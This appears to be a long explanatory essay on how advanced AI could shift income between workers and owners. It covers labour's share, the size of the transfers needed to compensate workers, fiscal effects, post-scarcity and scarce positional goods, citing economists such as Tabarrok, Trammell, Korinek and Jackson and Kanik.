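Albrecht is doubtful because investors need to be paid for waiting and for the wear and ageing of their equipment. He puts the reward for waiting at around 3% a year. AI chips can lose about 30% of their value in a year, mostly because newer ones are better. Investors would then need a return of about 33%, however much capital already existed. Faster progress in AI makes workers easier to replace, but it also makes existing equipment obsolete sooner.

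If the elasticity is 2 and the other figures are as in the table, the annual return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40% and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates.

| Return investors need | Where capital stops growing | Capital share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | It never stops | Towards 100% |
| 20% | 36 | 80% |
| 33% | 2 | 48% |

Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not take labour's share to zero. He argues that the economy would be in a middle zone most of the time, where capital's share is high but labour still matters, and where a tax on capital could reduce wages.

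But his description of the endpoint as a "knife-edge" goes too far. Capital can accumulate without limit only if the return is high enough, and a wide range of conditions could make it so. If better technology tripled the output from the same machines and workers, the return in this example would never fall below 48%, which is above Albrecht's 33%. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, give a set of conditions that would together take labour's share to zero. These include robots that can reproduce their own services and a minimum degree of patience among savers, but not perfect substitution.

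Obsolescence is also less of an obstacle than it seems. When a newer chip does more for the same price, the old chip loses value, but the economy's stock of computing power doesn't shrink, and the investor's next dollar buys more of it. Old chips also don't always lose value. In a June 2026 podcast, Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better AI models had given it more valuable uses.

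Physical limits are a better reason to expect accumulation to slow. If land or energy runs short, returns on capital fall however good the robots are. That would stop capital from growing forever, but it might not help workers, since the owners of land and energy could take the income instead.

### Would people still pay for people?

Labour could also keep a large share if people prefer to buy from other people. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that spending will move to a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for human involvement. A patient might accept an automated diagnosis, for example, but want a doctor to deliver it. Imas compares this shift to the one that moved 40% of American workers off farms.

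On Patel's podcast, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if it was made by a person than by AI. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the AI-made one lost none. People seem to pay for a connection with the maker, which is hard to provide on a large scale.

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human services could give labour most of the income if machines produced so much of everything else that people stopped caring about having more. For example, someone with a warehouse full of luxury cars would probably prefer a concert ticket to a second warehouse of cars.

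But he expects inventors to keep creating new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unaware that people would later buy cars and smartphones, might have predicted that they would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Human services also take time to enjoy, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending that time on human services. Finally, people who never tire of accumulating capital will tend to save the most, so over time their tastes will have more influence on what the economy produces.

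Neither side has much data. Economists don't know how much people would pay to keep a human involved in most services, and they can't survey people about products that don't exist yet. Even if Imas is partly right, labour's share could settle at a very low level. Trammell notes that a share stuck below 5%, or one that went mostly to a few star entertainers, would leave most people in nearly the same position as a share of zero.

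### Would people still own the machines?

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he objects to others that they leave unstated. These are that humanity survives and keeps control of AI systems far more capable than itself, that people rather than AIs own most of the capital, and that governments protect private property on any scale, even when someone claims to own a galaxy.

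He finds this combination hard to believe. If the law let AIs own property, they would probably be the best investors and would end up with most of the capital. If it did not, they would struggle to do business. He also questions why Albrecht would study how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. Albrecht could fairly answer that he is studying the transition to that world, which might take decades.

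Trammell and Patel can reply that their argument is conditional. They aim to show what Piketty's model implies for a world in which capital drives growth, and don't claim to cover every way AI could change society. They also argue that democracy could survive once people's work lost its value, if societies made a deliberate effort to keep power widely shared.

Mowshowitz's objection weakens their forecast of inequality among people more than their forecast for labour's share. If AIs owned the machines, labour's share could still fall to almost nothing, and people would also lose most of capital's share. If people stayed in control through democratic governments, Mowshowitz would expect voters to redistribute heavily long before a few families owned everything. Extreme inequality among people requires a state strong enough to protect owners from AIs but unwilling or unable to tax those owners.

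Growiec and colleagues make the assumption of human control explicit. They describe one future in which both AIs and people own capital, with the human part gradually shrinking to a negligible fraction of the economy, and another in which AIs seize everything. In the shared economy, inequality among people might decline after an initial rise, because most of the growth would go to the AIs. If the AIs took all the capital, they would also decide what people received, and no human government could redistribute anything.

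## How large a transfer would keep workers from losing?

A fairly small transfer might keep workers as a group from losing to AI if governments can still tax and spend and AI makes the economy grow much faster. In September 2026 the economist Alex Tabarrok put the cost at between nothing and 5.3% of GDP across three scenarios, in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Giving workers the same share of income as before could cost seven times as much.

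### Tabarrok's calculation

Labour income equals GDP multiplied by labour's share. Tabarrok's benchmark is a world without AI in which real GDP per person grows by 2% a year for ten years and workers receive 60% of GDP. If GDP per person starts at 100, it reaches 121.9, and workers get 73.1.

If AI raises growth to 5% a year, GDP reaches 162.9 instead. Workers need 73.1 of that to be no worse off, so their share can fall to about 45%. At 10% growth GDP reaches 259.4, and their share can fall to about 28%. In general:

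Transfer needed (as a share of GDP) = 60% × (GDP without AI ÷ GDP with AI) − labour's share with AI

If the answer is negative, workers gain without any transfer. The 60% starting share is higher than today's US share, but any starting share can fall by a quarter at 5% growth, and by just over half at 10%, before workers lose.

Tabarrok applies this to three views of AI. The pessimist, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, thinks AI isn't productive enough to replace many workers profitably. The economist-optimist, whose view is close to Tabarrok's own, expects automation to also create new tasks for people. The techno-optimist, following Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expects AI to displace three-quarters of labour income while growth reaches 10% a year. The last column below adds the cost of a different aim, restoring labour's old share of income.

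| View | Annual growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer to match pay without AI | Transfer to restore a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Economist-optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | 8.6% of GDP |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |

### Compensation or an equal share

Much of the dispute over how large the transfer should be is about its aim. In the techno-optimist case, with GDP starting at 100 and taxes and depreciation left out, workers would have received 73.1 and owners 48.8 without AI.

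| Aim | Transfer (share of GDP) | Workers receive | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0% | 59.4 | 200.0 |
| Keep workers at today's income | 0.2% | 60.0 | 199.4 |
| Match their income without AI | 5.3% | 73.1 | 186.2 |
| Restore their 60% share | 37.1% | 155.6 | 103.7 |

The faster AI makes the economy grow, the more it matters whether the aim is to compensate workers or to have them share in the growth. In this scenario, two people who agree on every forecast but disagree about the aim would favor transfers that differ by 32% of GDP. In the pessimist's scenario, the gap would be only 0.7% of GDP.

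Tabarrok thinks workers care about how much they earn, not their share of GDP. In Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026), he points out that labour's share reached local peaks in the recessions of 2008 and 2020 because output was shrinking faster than pay, though these were bad years for workers. He dismisses the objection that workers would have earned more if their share had stayed constant while output grew just as much.

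He is right that such a world may never have been possible, since owners might not have built the machines for a smaller return. But his own benchmark, a decade without AI, is just as hypothetical. And a government can raise workers' incomes after the market has divided output, so a falling market share doesn't determine what they should end up with. The practical obstacle is the size of the transfer. A transfer of 37% of GDP is more than twice what US federal taxes now raise, about 17%, and collecting it would probably shrink the output available to share. A transfer of 5.3% is much more plausible, and part of it could come as lower taxes on wages.

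### Winners and losers among workers

Keeping total pay constant can leave millions of people much worse off, as Tabarrok accepts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, shows how much difference this makes. It divides workers into two groups. "Cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which AI can affect directly. The other group is everyone else, such as electricians and builders.

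In their extreme scenario AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. Those two changes almost exactly cancel out, so Tabarrok's formula gives a transfer of roughly zero. The percentages in the paper imply this division of income, for every $100 of GDP there would have been without AI:

| Who receives it | Without AI | With AI | Change |
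|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | $40.0 | $72.6 | +$32.6 |
| Cognitive occupations | $37.4 | $25.8 | −$11.6 |
| All other occupations | $22.6 | $34.0 | +$11.4 |
| Total | $100.0 | $132.4 | +$32.4 |

Making up cognitive workers' losses would take about 9% of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues compare to Social Security and Medicare combined. This figure is rough. It is too high in that it includes the old wages of people who have since found work in other occupations. But it leaves out anyone who loses while their group gains, because the model assumes everyone in a group earns the same wage. In the middle scenario, which is close to what the median American in their survey expects, cognitive workers' pay falls by 4.6%, and making up that loss would take about 1.6% of GDP.

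Workers who gain from AI could fund the transfer instead of owners. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also splits workers into those whom AI helps and those whom it replaces, and has the first group compensate the second. To keep the ratio between their after-tax wages fixed, the government has to tax the winners more heavily as AI spreads, because the gap in their pre-tax pay keeps widening. In the extreme scenario above, a government could tax owners, whose income is up 81%, or electricians and builders, whose wages are up 34%.

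Losses can also last for years after the total has recovered. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced them, American telephone operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work, according to research cited by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* Places hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained all their jobs, but almost entirely because newcomers filled them. Few of the people who had lost jobs found new ones there.

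### When growth is ordinary

Compensation is hardest to pay for when labour's share falls and growth barely rises. If labour's share fell from 60% to 45% while growth stayed at 2%, the transfer would be 15% of GDP. AI would have added no extra output to fund it, so the transfer would simply return to workers the income that had shifted to owners.

The pessimist's scenario is close to this, with GDP after ten years only about 1% higher than without AI. The transfer is smaller than the techno-optimist's, at 2.7% rather than 5.3%, but it would take about 70% of what owners gained from AI, compared with 9% in the techno-optimist's case. If the tax that funded it reduced output by even 1%, the gain in GDP would disappear, and either workers or owners would be worse off than without AI.

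Korinek and colleagues found a similar case within the range of assumptions they consider reasonable. In that case, AI is moderately capable, nearly always replaces people rather than helping them, and creates no new tasks, while capital is hard to add. GDP is 7.2% higher, but total pay falls, and protecting the income of cognitive occupations would take 84% of the extra GDP.

The size of the transfer depends heavily on how easily firms can add capital, such as data centres and equipment. When adding capital is hard, owners of existing capital earn a higher return. Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario with the same AI but different supplies of capital. With the scarcest supply, GDP rises by 21% and labour's share drops to 41%, so workers as a group would need a transfer of about 8% of GDP to avoid a loss. With the most plentiful supply, GDP rises by 43%, labour's share is 49%,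 and workers as a group earn about 17% more than they would have without AI.

### The order of events

Tabarrok's figures are for ten years from now, so they depend on growth having had a decade to build up before labour's share reaches its lowest point. Suppose the techno-optimist is right about 10% growth, but labour's share falls to 22.9% in year five instead of year ten. The transfer needed that year would be 18% of GDP. If the share then stayed at 22.9% and growth continued, workers would no longer need a transfer by year 13. A very large transfer could thus be needed for only a few years, which would be hard to manage for governments that take years to pass a tax.

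Dynan and colleagues see one good reason to wait, since policy could then target the harms that actually appear. But most of the policy debate about Chinese imports came after the damage was entrenched, and delay could leave owners too powerful to tax, as Huang and Manning also warn. Legislators could instead set triggers in advance. For example, a programme to help displaced workers could start automatically if unemployment stayed above a chosen level.

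### What growth would do for the budget

Faster growth would improve the US government's finances, but perhaps by less than one might expect. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes official forecasts for Congress, expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. Dynan and colleagues estimated how four versions of AI would affect that debt if Congress kept its current policies.

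| Who gets the extra income | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to current income | 0.5 points | None | 136% of GDP |
| The richest fifth | 0.5 points | None | 126% of GDP |
| The richest fifth, while others lose jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | 126% of GDP |
| Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 1 point | 6% | 126% of GDP |

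Debt is lower when the richest fifth take all the gains, because they pay a higher average tax rate (25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households). The last case has twice the productivity boost of the others, but debt is no lower because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only about 15% of the new capital income. If the richest fifth received the same gains partly as wages, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

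Even the 39-point improvement in the first case depends partly on an assumption about who shares in the growth. About 30 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions for people who have already retired, for instance, rise with prices, not wages, so retirees would fall further behind workers as AI made the country richer. Congress has usually kept taxes and many kinds of spending roughly in line with GDP, and if it did so again, much of the saving would disappear. Congress would face the same choice as in Tabarrok's example, between protecting people's current living standards and letting them keep pace with the economy.

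A falling labour share could also cut the revenue available for transfers, since governments tax wages more heavily than profits. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, a paper from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that this is unlikely. ITIF calculated that federal revenue would fall below its starting level only if labour's share dropped from 57% to about 52% in one year. For revenue to stay below that level, the share would have to fall to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

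That is an easy standard for a government to meet. The calculation appears to use growth in current dollars, about 4% a year, so some of the extra revenue is only inflation. With real growth of 2%, the same method gives a year-ten threshold of about 39%. ITIF also leaves out any tax on the income that moves to owners, which makes its thresholds too high. More importantly, revenue can stay above today's level and still fall well short of what the government would have collected if labour's share had not fallen.

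The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, estimated that shortfall and found that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, and by about twice as much if labour's share of income did not fall, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) puts the forecast deficit for that year at $2.2 trillion.

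Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, are more hopeful about growth. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. But AI could undo more than half of that improvement if it also lengthened retirements, put people out of work, shifted income to capital, raised interest rates and set off an arms race. The $216 billion in the Yale estimate is roughly 0.6% of GDP, well under half of the amount needed to compensate cognitive workers in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario.

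## Would abundance make distribution unimportant?

Abundance could make it very cheap to end poverty, but someone would still have to pay for it, and growth can't increase the supply of everything people want. The techno-optimist in Tabarrok's calculation expects growth of 10% a year, and workers would still need a transfer at that rate. Others expect far more growth, enough to bring about post-scarcity, in which most goods people want cost little or nothing and nobody needs to worry about who gets what.

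### The case for post-scarcity

The price of a chair covers the carpenter's wage, the wood and the saw, and the price of the saw covers the wages of the people who made it. Human work adds to the cost at every stage. Trammell argued in a June 2026 debate with Imas, published as Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that in that sense nobody has yet completely automated anything. Even for computers and electronics made in the United States, capital receives only about half of the value across the whole supply chain.

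If robots could run every stage, including mining and building more robots, wages would drop out of the price. The cost of a chair would then fall towards the cost of the energy, materials and land that went into it, as long as competition stopped owners from charging more. The robots would also multiply. Forethought published a simple equation for this by Trammell:

Robots added in a year = sAK − δK

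Here K is the number of robots, s is the fraction of them that build other robots, A is the number each of those builds per year, and δ is the fraction of all robots that wear out each year. If half the robots each build two more a year and a tenth wear out, the stock grows by 90% a year and is about 600 times as large after ten years.

A small transfer would make poor people much better off in such an economy. If output per person rose a hundredfold, 1% of it would give everyone as much as the average person produces today, and owners could keep the other 99%. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* allows that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor live in great luxury.

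Inequality above that level might hardly affect anyone's wellbeing. In one of Trammell's illustrations, a person with K units of machine-made goods gets 10(1 − e^−K) units of wellbeing from them. Someone with 5 units of goods gets 9.93 units of wellbeing, and someone with 500 gets almost exactly 10, which is less than 1% more.

That result depends on wellbeing having a ceiling. If each doubling of income instead adds the same amount of wellbeing, being a hundred times richer than someone else adds as much wellbeing in a rich world as in a poor one. Trammell doubts that everyone would reach a ceiling. He suggests some people would always want more years of life, for example, or changes to their brains that let them experience more.

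### Keynes, Bastani and Musk on ownership

The idea is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century. He put great faith in compound interest, calculating that the £40,000 Queen Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's Spanish treasure, growing at 3¼% a year, would have become £4 billion by 1930, about the value of all Britain's foreign investments. He thought a 15-hour working week might be enough to keep people contented.

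Keynes was broadly right about growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British output per person in 2001 was already 3.7 times its 1930 level. But most full-time employees still work more than twice the hours Keynes suggested.

Keynes wrote little in his essay about who would own the capital. He considered how well off people would be on average, and expected more and more people to be free from economic worry. He relied on private accumulation to bring that about, and thought society could discard the unjust customs that governed the distribution of wealth only afterwards.

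The British writer Bastani made ownership central in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). As Exeposé (2019) reported, he expects solar power, gene editing, asteroid mining and food grown from cells to become ever cheaper, as computing has, until there is an "extreme supply" of vital goods. He thinks capitalism will keep these goods artificially scarce unless politics prevents it, because companies need scarcity to sell at a profit. His remedies include state banks and universal basic services that would bring much of the economy into public ownership, according to The Pensive Quill's *Getting Lost on Road to Communist Utopia* (2020).

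Bastani has a point about artificial scarcity, since copyright lets the owner of a computer program charge for copies that cost almost nothing to make. His account of how to reach public ownership is weaker. The academic review *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'* criticises the book for lacking a theory of power. UnHerd objects that capitalist companies and countries achieved most of the advances he relies on. If so, replacing private owners too early might delay the abundance he wants to share.

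Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicts abundance without proposing any change in who owns the machines. In January he said that people would have a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income" and that saving for retirement "won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He has called donations to American children's investment accounts a nice gesture but thinks saving will be unnecessary (Fox Business, *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*).

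In July Musk said the US Treasury should "issue people checks" if AI removes the need for most human work. *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) notes that he gave no amount, eligibility rules or source of funding. He argued that the payments need not cause inflation, because machines would produce goods faster than people could consume them. He may be right about prices, but the checks are still a transfer, so his version of abundance needs redistribution as much as anyone else's. The main difference is that he expects redistribution to be easy.

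American healthcare is a reason to doubt that abundance would make distribution unimportant. At the White House on 29 September, Musk told reporters that AI and robots would give everyone better medical care than he gets now. A reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job." *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts the exchange and gives two figures that support the reporter. The United States spends almost twice as much per person on healthcare as comparable rich countries, yet 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any time last year.

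### What stays scarce

Machines can't make more natural beaches or more land within walking distance of a city centre. Trammell also lists historical artefacts and fast routes, such as flight paths cleared for private jets. Technology can loosen some of these limits. Robots could build taller blocks near the centre, and better transport could bring more places within reach of it. But building ten times as many homes beside a beach would change what the beach is like.

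In the post-scarcity argument, prices can fall no lower than the cost of energy and raw materials. That cost looks minor today, since mining accounts for only 1.2% of US GDP. But several hundred times as many robots would need a great deal of both, and households would have to bid against the robots' owners for them. A family whose income had risen more slowly than the owners' might find heating harder to afford, even as chairs and clothes became almost free.

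Other goods are scarce because their value depends on having more or better than other people. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). For example, a degree does less to get someone a good job when every other applicant has one too.

Trammell describes related "contest goods", such as legal services, marketing and weapons. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on lawyers, neither is necessarily more likely to win. Some contests would absorb more of a rich society's income than others. Beyond a certain point, more lawyers may stop affecting the verdict, so spending on them would level off. In a war that the bigger spender is almost sure to win, each side has a reason to keep spending more.

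People may also value exclusivity for its own sake. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone. Willemyns argues in *At least you're likable*, a reply to Imas, that people don't have to compete in a single ranking. A society with many separate fields could let more people be admired for something. That would help people competing for admiration, such as aspiring musicians and chess players, more than two families who want the same house.

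Human attention is limited by the length of the day. A country can't give everyone a full-time carer, because nobody would be left to do anything else. If spending shifts towards human services, as Imas expects, carers' pay would rise. But a retired person living on a small transfer might own many gadgets and still be unable to afford a daily visit from a human nurse.

Political power is the scarce good that matters most for the post-scarcity argument, because the transfer depends on it. One person's influence over a law comes at the expense of someone else's, however rich they both are. Imas worries about people having to rely on a government check for their basic needs. Workers can now earn an income whoever is in office, but without that option they would be at the mercy of elected officials. Abundance would make the transfer cheaper for officials to fund, but it would also leave recipients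 with less power to insist on it.

### A hundredfold rise in a seaside town

Suppose a town of 100 households has 20 homes on the beach and plenty inland. Every household would pay up to a fifth of its income to live on the beach, so the 20 richest get those homes. They have to outbid the 21st-richest household, so the rent settles at about what that household would pay. It earns $150,000 a year, which makes the rent $30,000 a year, as much as the poorest household earns.

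Now suppose incomes rise while machine-made goods and inland homes cost the same as before. The table follows the poorest household.

| | Today | Every income rises 100 times | Its income rises 10 times, richer ones 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its income | $30,000 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Cost of food, clothes, medicine and an inland home | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| That cost as a share of its income | 80% | 0.8% | 8% |
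| Rent of a beach home | $30,000 | $3 million | $30 million |
| Years of its income needed for one year's rent | 1 | 1 | 100 |

If every income rises a hundredfold, the poorest household no longer has to worry about food, medicine or shelter, but it is no closer to affording a home on the beach, where the same 20 families still live. Most of the extra money spent on beach homes goes to their owners, so a family that bought one before the boom makes a large gain without producing anything.

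The last column is closer to what Trammell and Patel expect of full automation. The poorest household is ten times richer and can easily buy what it needs, but a beach home has become much harder for it to afford. That might not matter much if only sea views were scarce, but it would matter a great deal if homes near a good hospital or the household's own relatives were scarce.

The example may understate how much the rent would rise, because people with everything else they want might spend well over a fifth of their income on the one thing still in short supply. But virtual worlds or new towns on other coasts might reduce demand for this beach.

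If 100 families want 20 beachfront homes, redistribution can change which families get them or who receives the rent, but it can't make room for all 100. If all incomes were equal, the homes would go to the families who cared most about living by the beach, and a tax on the rent could compensate the others.

### Would savings still matter?

Some people argue that owning capital will matter more than ever once AI replaces labour. Astral Codex Ten summarises their argument before replying to it. AI would replace entrepreneurs as well as employees, so nobody could get rich by founding a company. Everyone would get similar investment advice from AI and earn similar returns, so the relative sizes of fortunes would stay roughly as they were when automation arrived. Money would also buy results more easily, because investors could pay to run more copies of the best AI instead of having to find and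 persuade talented people.

The reply is that saving beforehand may be pointless. AI might kill everyone, or change society so thoroughly that existing property rights lose their meaning. Voters might tax large fortunes away, which Astral Codex Ten considers pretty likely. If machines made nearly everything for almost nothing, there might be little left to spend savings on.

Trammell takes a middle position on Patel's podcast. If capital became productive enough to replace most workers, he would expect high interest rates or rapidly falling prices, and either would greatly increase what a small amount of savings could buy. In an extreme example from Astral Codex Ten, someone on a basic income of $50,000 invests half of it in a year when investments grow a thousandfold, and has $25 million by the next year.

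The value of saving more therefore depends on what the money is for. A person who wants only a comfortable life might need very little savings, or none if the government provides a generous transfer. But people who want a beach house or political influence would be bidding against others whose fortunes were growing just as quickly, so each extra dollar saved in advance would still help them.

What people own also matters. Astral Codex Ten predicts that land on Earth will soar in value if humanity grows and spreads into space. This prediction and Trammell and Patel's doubts about ordinary houses could both be right if the rich bid up the price of rare locations and ignore everywhere else.

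Musk's advice to stop worrying about retirement is risky because saving too little could do much more harm than saving too much. People who save money they turn out not to need miss out on some holidays, but those who don't save and then lose their jobs before prices fall or transfers begin could be poor with no way to earn a living. Many people already have little saved. In a Federal Reserve survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses.

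### Absolute and relative income

Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above others. He thought people might soon meet their absolute needs but never their relative ones. If everyone's income rose a hundredfold, the poorest household in the seaside town would gain enormously if only absolute income affected wellbeing, but nothing if only relative income did.

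The economist Richard Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) found evidence for the relative view. Richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had not become clearly happier as the country grew richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor people within a country would suggest. But they also found that the United States had not become happier with growth.

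Other studies have measured more directly how people react to others' incomes. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) found that Americans were less happy when their neighbours earned more, by roughly as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told a random selection of University of California staff about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than the typical person in their department and type of job became less satisfied, while better-paid staff became no more satisfied. The random selection makes this stronger evidence than Luttmer's, but people may resent unequal pay for similar work more than a stranger's wealth.

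Absolute and relative income therefore both seem to matter, but nobody knows how much each would matter at much higher incomes. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that, for most Americans, emotional wellbeing keeps rising with each proportional increase in income, even among high earners. This fits the view that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing better than the view that the gains stop at a fairly low income. But people with high incomes also have more than others, so such surveys can't separate the effects of absolute and relative income, and they don't include any country where the poorest household has $3 million a year.

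*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that hopes that abundance will end conflict over resources, between citizens or states, usually assume that people care more about absolute gains than about their relative position. The evidence only partly supports that assumption, and it can't settle whether the remaining gaps would be unfair. Happiness surveys also miss one large absolute gain, survival, because they leave out people who have died. If the price of a life-saving drug falls from $10,000 to $1, a patient who couldn't afford it before survives, however much richer the neighbours have become.

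## Do owners gain from AI at workers' expense?

Owners can gain from AI without workers as a group losing, because AI adds to what an economy produces. Some workers still lose, and the people who gain most are often other workers. Owners are most likely to gain at workers' expense when AI replaces people without making things much cheaper, or when the companies selling AI face little competition.

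### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Automation makes things cheaper, and people who pay less for one thing can buy more of it or buy something else, which somebody has to produce. A common version of the zero-sum view overlooks this extra work. It assumes that an economy has only so much work to do, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Economists call this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, gives the example of cash machines. They took over part of a bank teller's job but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

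Tellers were lucky, though. In the translation example, AI cut translators' pay from $65 to $20 per contract and the price from $100 to $70. For translators to earn as much in total as before, customers would have to order 3.25 times as many translations. A 30% price cut is unlikely to increase demand that much, so translators probably lose. But each customer has $30 to spend elsewhere, and if they spend it on restaurant meals, for example, restaurants need more cooks. It is therefore a fallacy to assume that all workers must lose because translators did.

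People would have work to do even if AI were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Albrecht imagines AI that is 100 times as good as humans at coding and 10 times as good at caring for people. If the AI spends an hour on care, it replaces 10 hours of human care but gives up code that would take a person 100 hours to write. People who provide the same care give up only 10 hours of their own coding, so it makes sense to let AI write the code and leave care to people.

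That guarantees people something to do, but not a decent wage. If an hour of AI time cost $50, nobody would need to pay a human carer more than $5 an hour for care that AI could provide equally well. Albrecht accepts that wages for such tasks may fall, and thinks the lower wages are what keep people competitive.

Workers can also lose when automation saves very little. Suppose AI does a $100 task for $98. The worker loses $100 of income while everyone else gains only $2, so there is almost no new spending to create other jobs. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. An AI that did the task for $5 would displace the same worker, but it would free $95 for other spending.

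### When workers gain from other workers' losses

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show how AI can divide workers even when no owner takes a share. Their model has three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, such as translators and customer-service staff. The second group, such as software architects, builds AI but could also work elsewhere. The third group, such as nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor can be replaced by it, but produces more with its help.

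Workers in the first group, whom AI replaces, can't earn more than the price of the AI that does their job, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Builders' wages rise faster than GDP, because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. The third group's wages rise in line with GDP. The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's illustrative cases, in which the groups are equally large and only the second can build AI. Every wage starts at 100.

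| AI's productivity (1 = when firms start using it) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of workers AI replaces | 100 | 69 | 46 | 17 |
| Wage of workers who build AI | 100 | 139 | 186 | 336 |
| Wage of everyone else | 100 | 104 | 116 | 177 |
| GDP | 100 | 104 | 116 | 177 |
| Tax on builders' pay that would restore replaced workers' old wage | 0% | 22% | 29% | 25% |

The tax rises at first because the losses come faster than the growth. It falls later because builders earn enough that a smaller share of their pay covers the losses. If replaced workers can also help build AI, for instance by checking its output, their wages eventually stop falling and grow with GDP again.

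In this model, retraining translators as AI engineers helps those who switch, but it doesn't narrow the wage gap between the two jobs. The extra engineers make AI cheaper to build, which lowers the pay of the remaining translators.

The competitive version of the model contains no machines, land or profits, so wages make up all of GDP. That is a large omission when AI companies spend so much on data centres. Jackson and Kanik point out that the same reasoning applies to any scarce input used to make AI. If chips or energy are scarcer than engineers, the gains in the builders' row go to the owners of chips and energy instead, and the outcome looks much more like a conflict between workers and owners.

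Owners also profit when one company controls AI, because a monopolist sells less AI at a higher price. Replaced workers are then competing with something more expensive, so their wages fall less than under competition, but builders' wages and GDP also rise less. A tax on the monopolist's profit can't fully compensate replaced workers at first, because their losses begin immediately and the profit is tiny at first. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, profit covers the losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms began to use it. They conclude that competition combined with redistribution would leave every group of workers better off than monopoly does, though they don't study whether monopoly profits speed up the development of AI.

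Economists disagree about how much this protection should influence policy. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that AI companies' market power already shields workers at consumers' expense, so a tax that raised AI prices further would hurt consumers and do little more for workers. But Athey and Scott Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports its AI and find conditions in which market power leads to a "double harm" for displaced workers. For example, a foreign supplier could set its price just low enough that firms replace their staff, then keep nearly all of the saving. Wages would fall at home, prices would barely change, and most of the money that could have compensated the workers who lost out would be abroad.

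### A smaller share and a bigger wage

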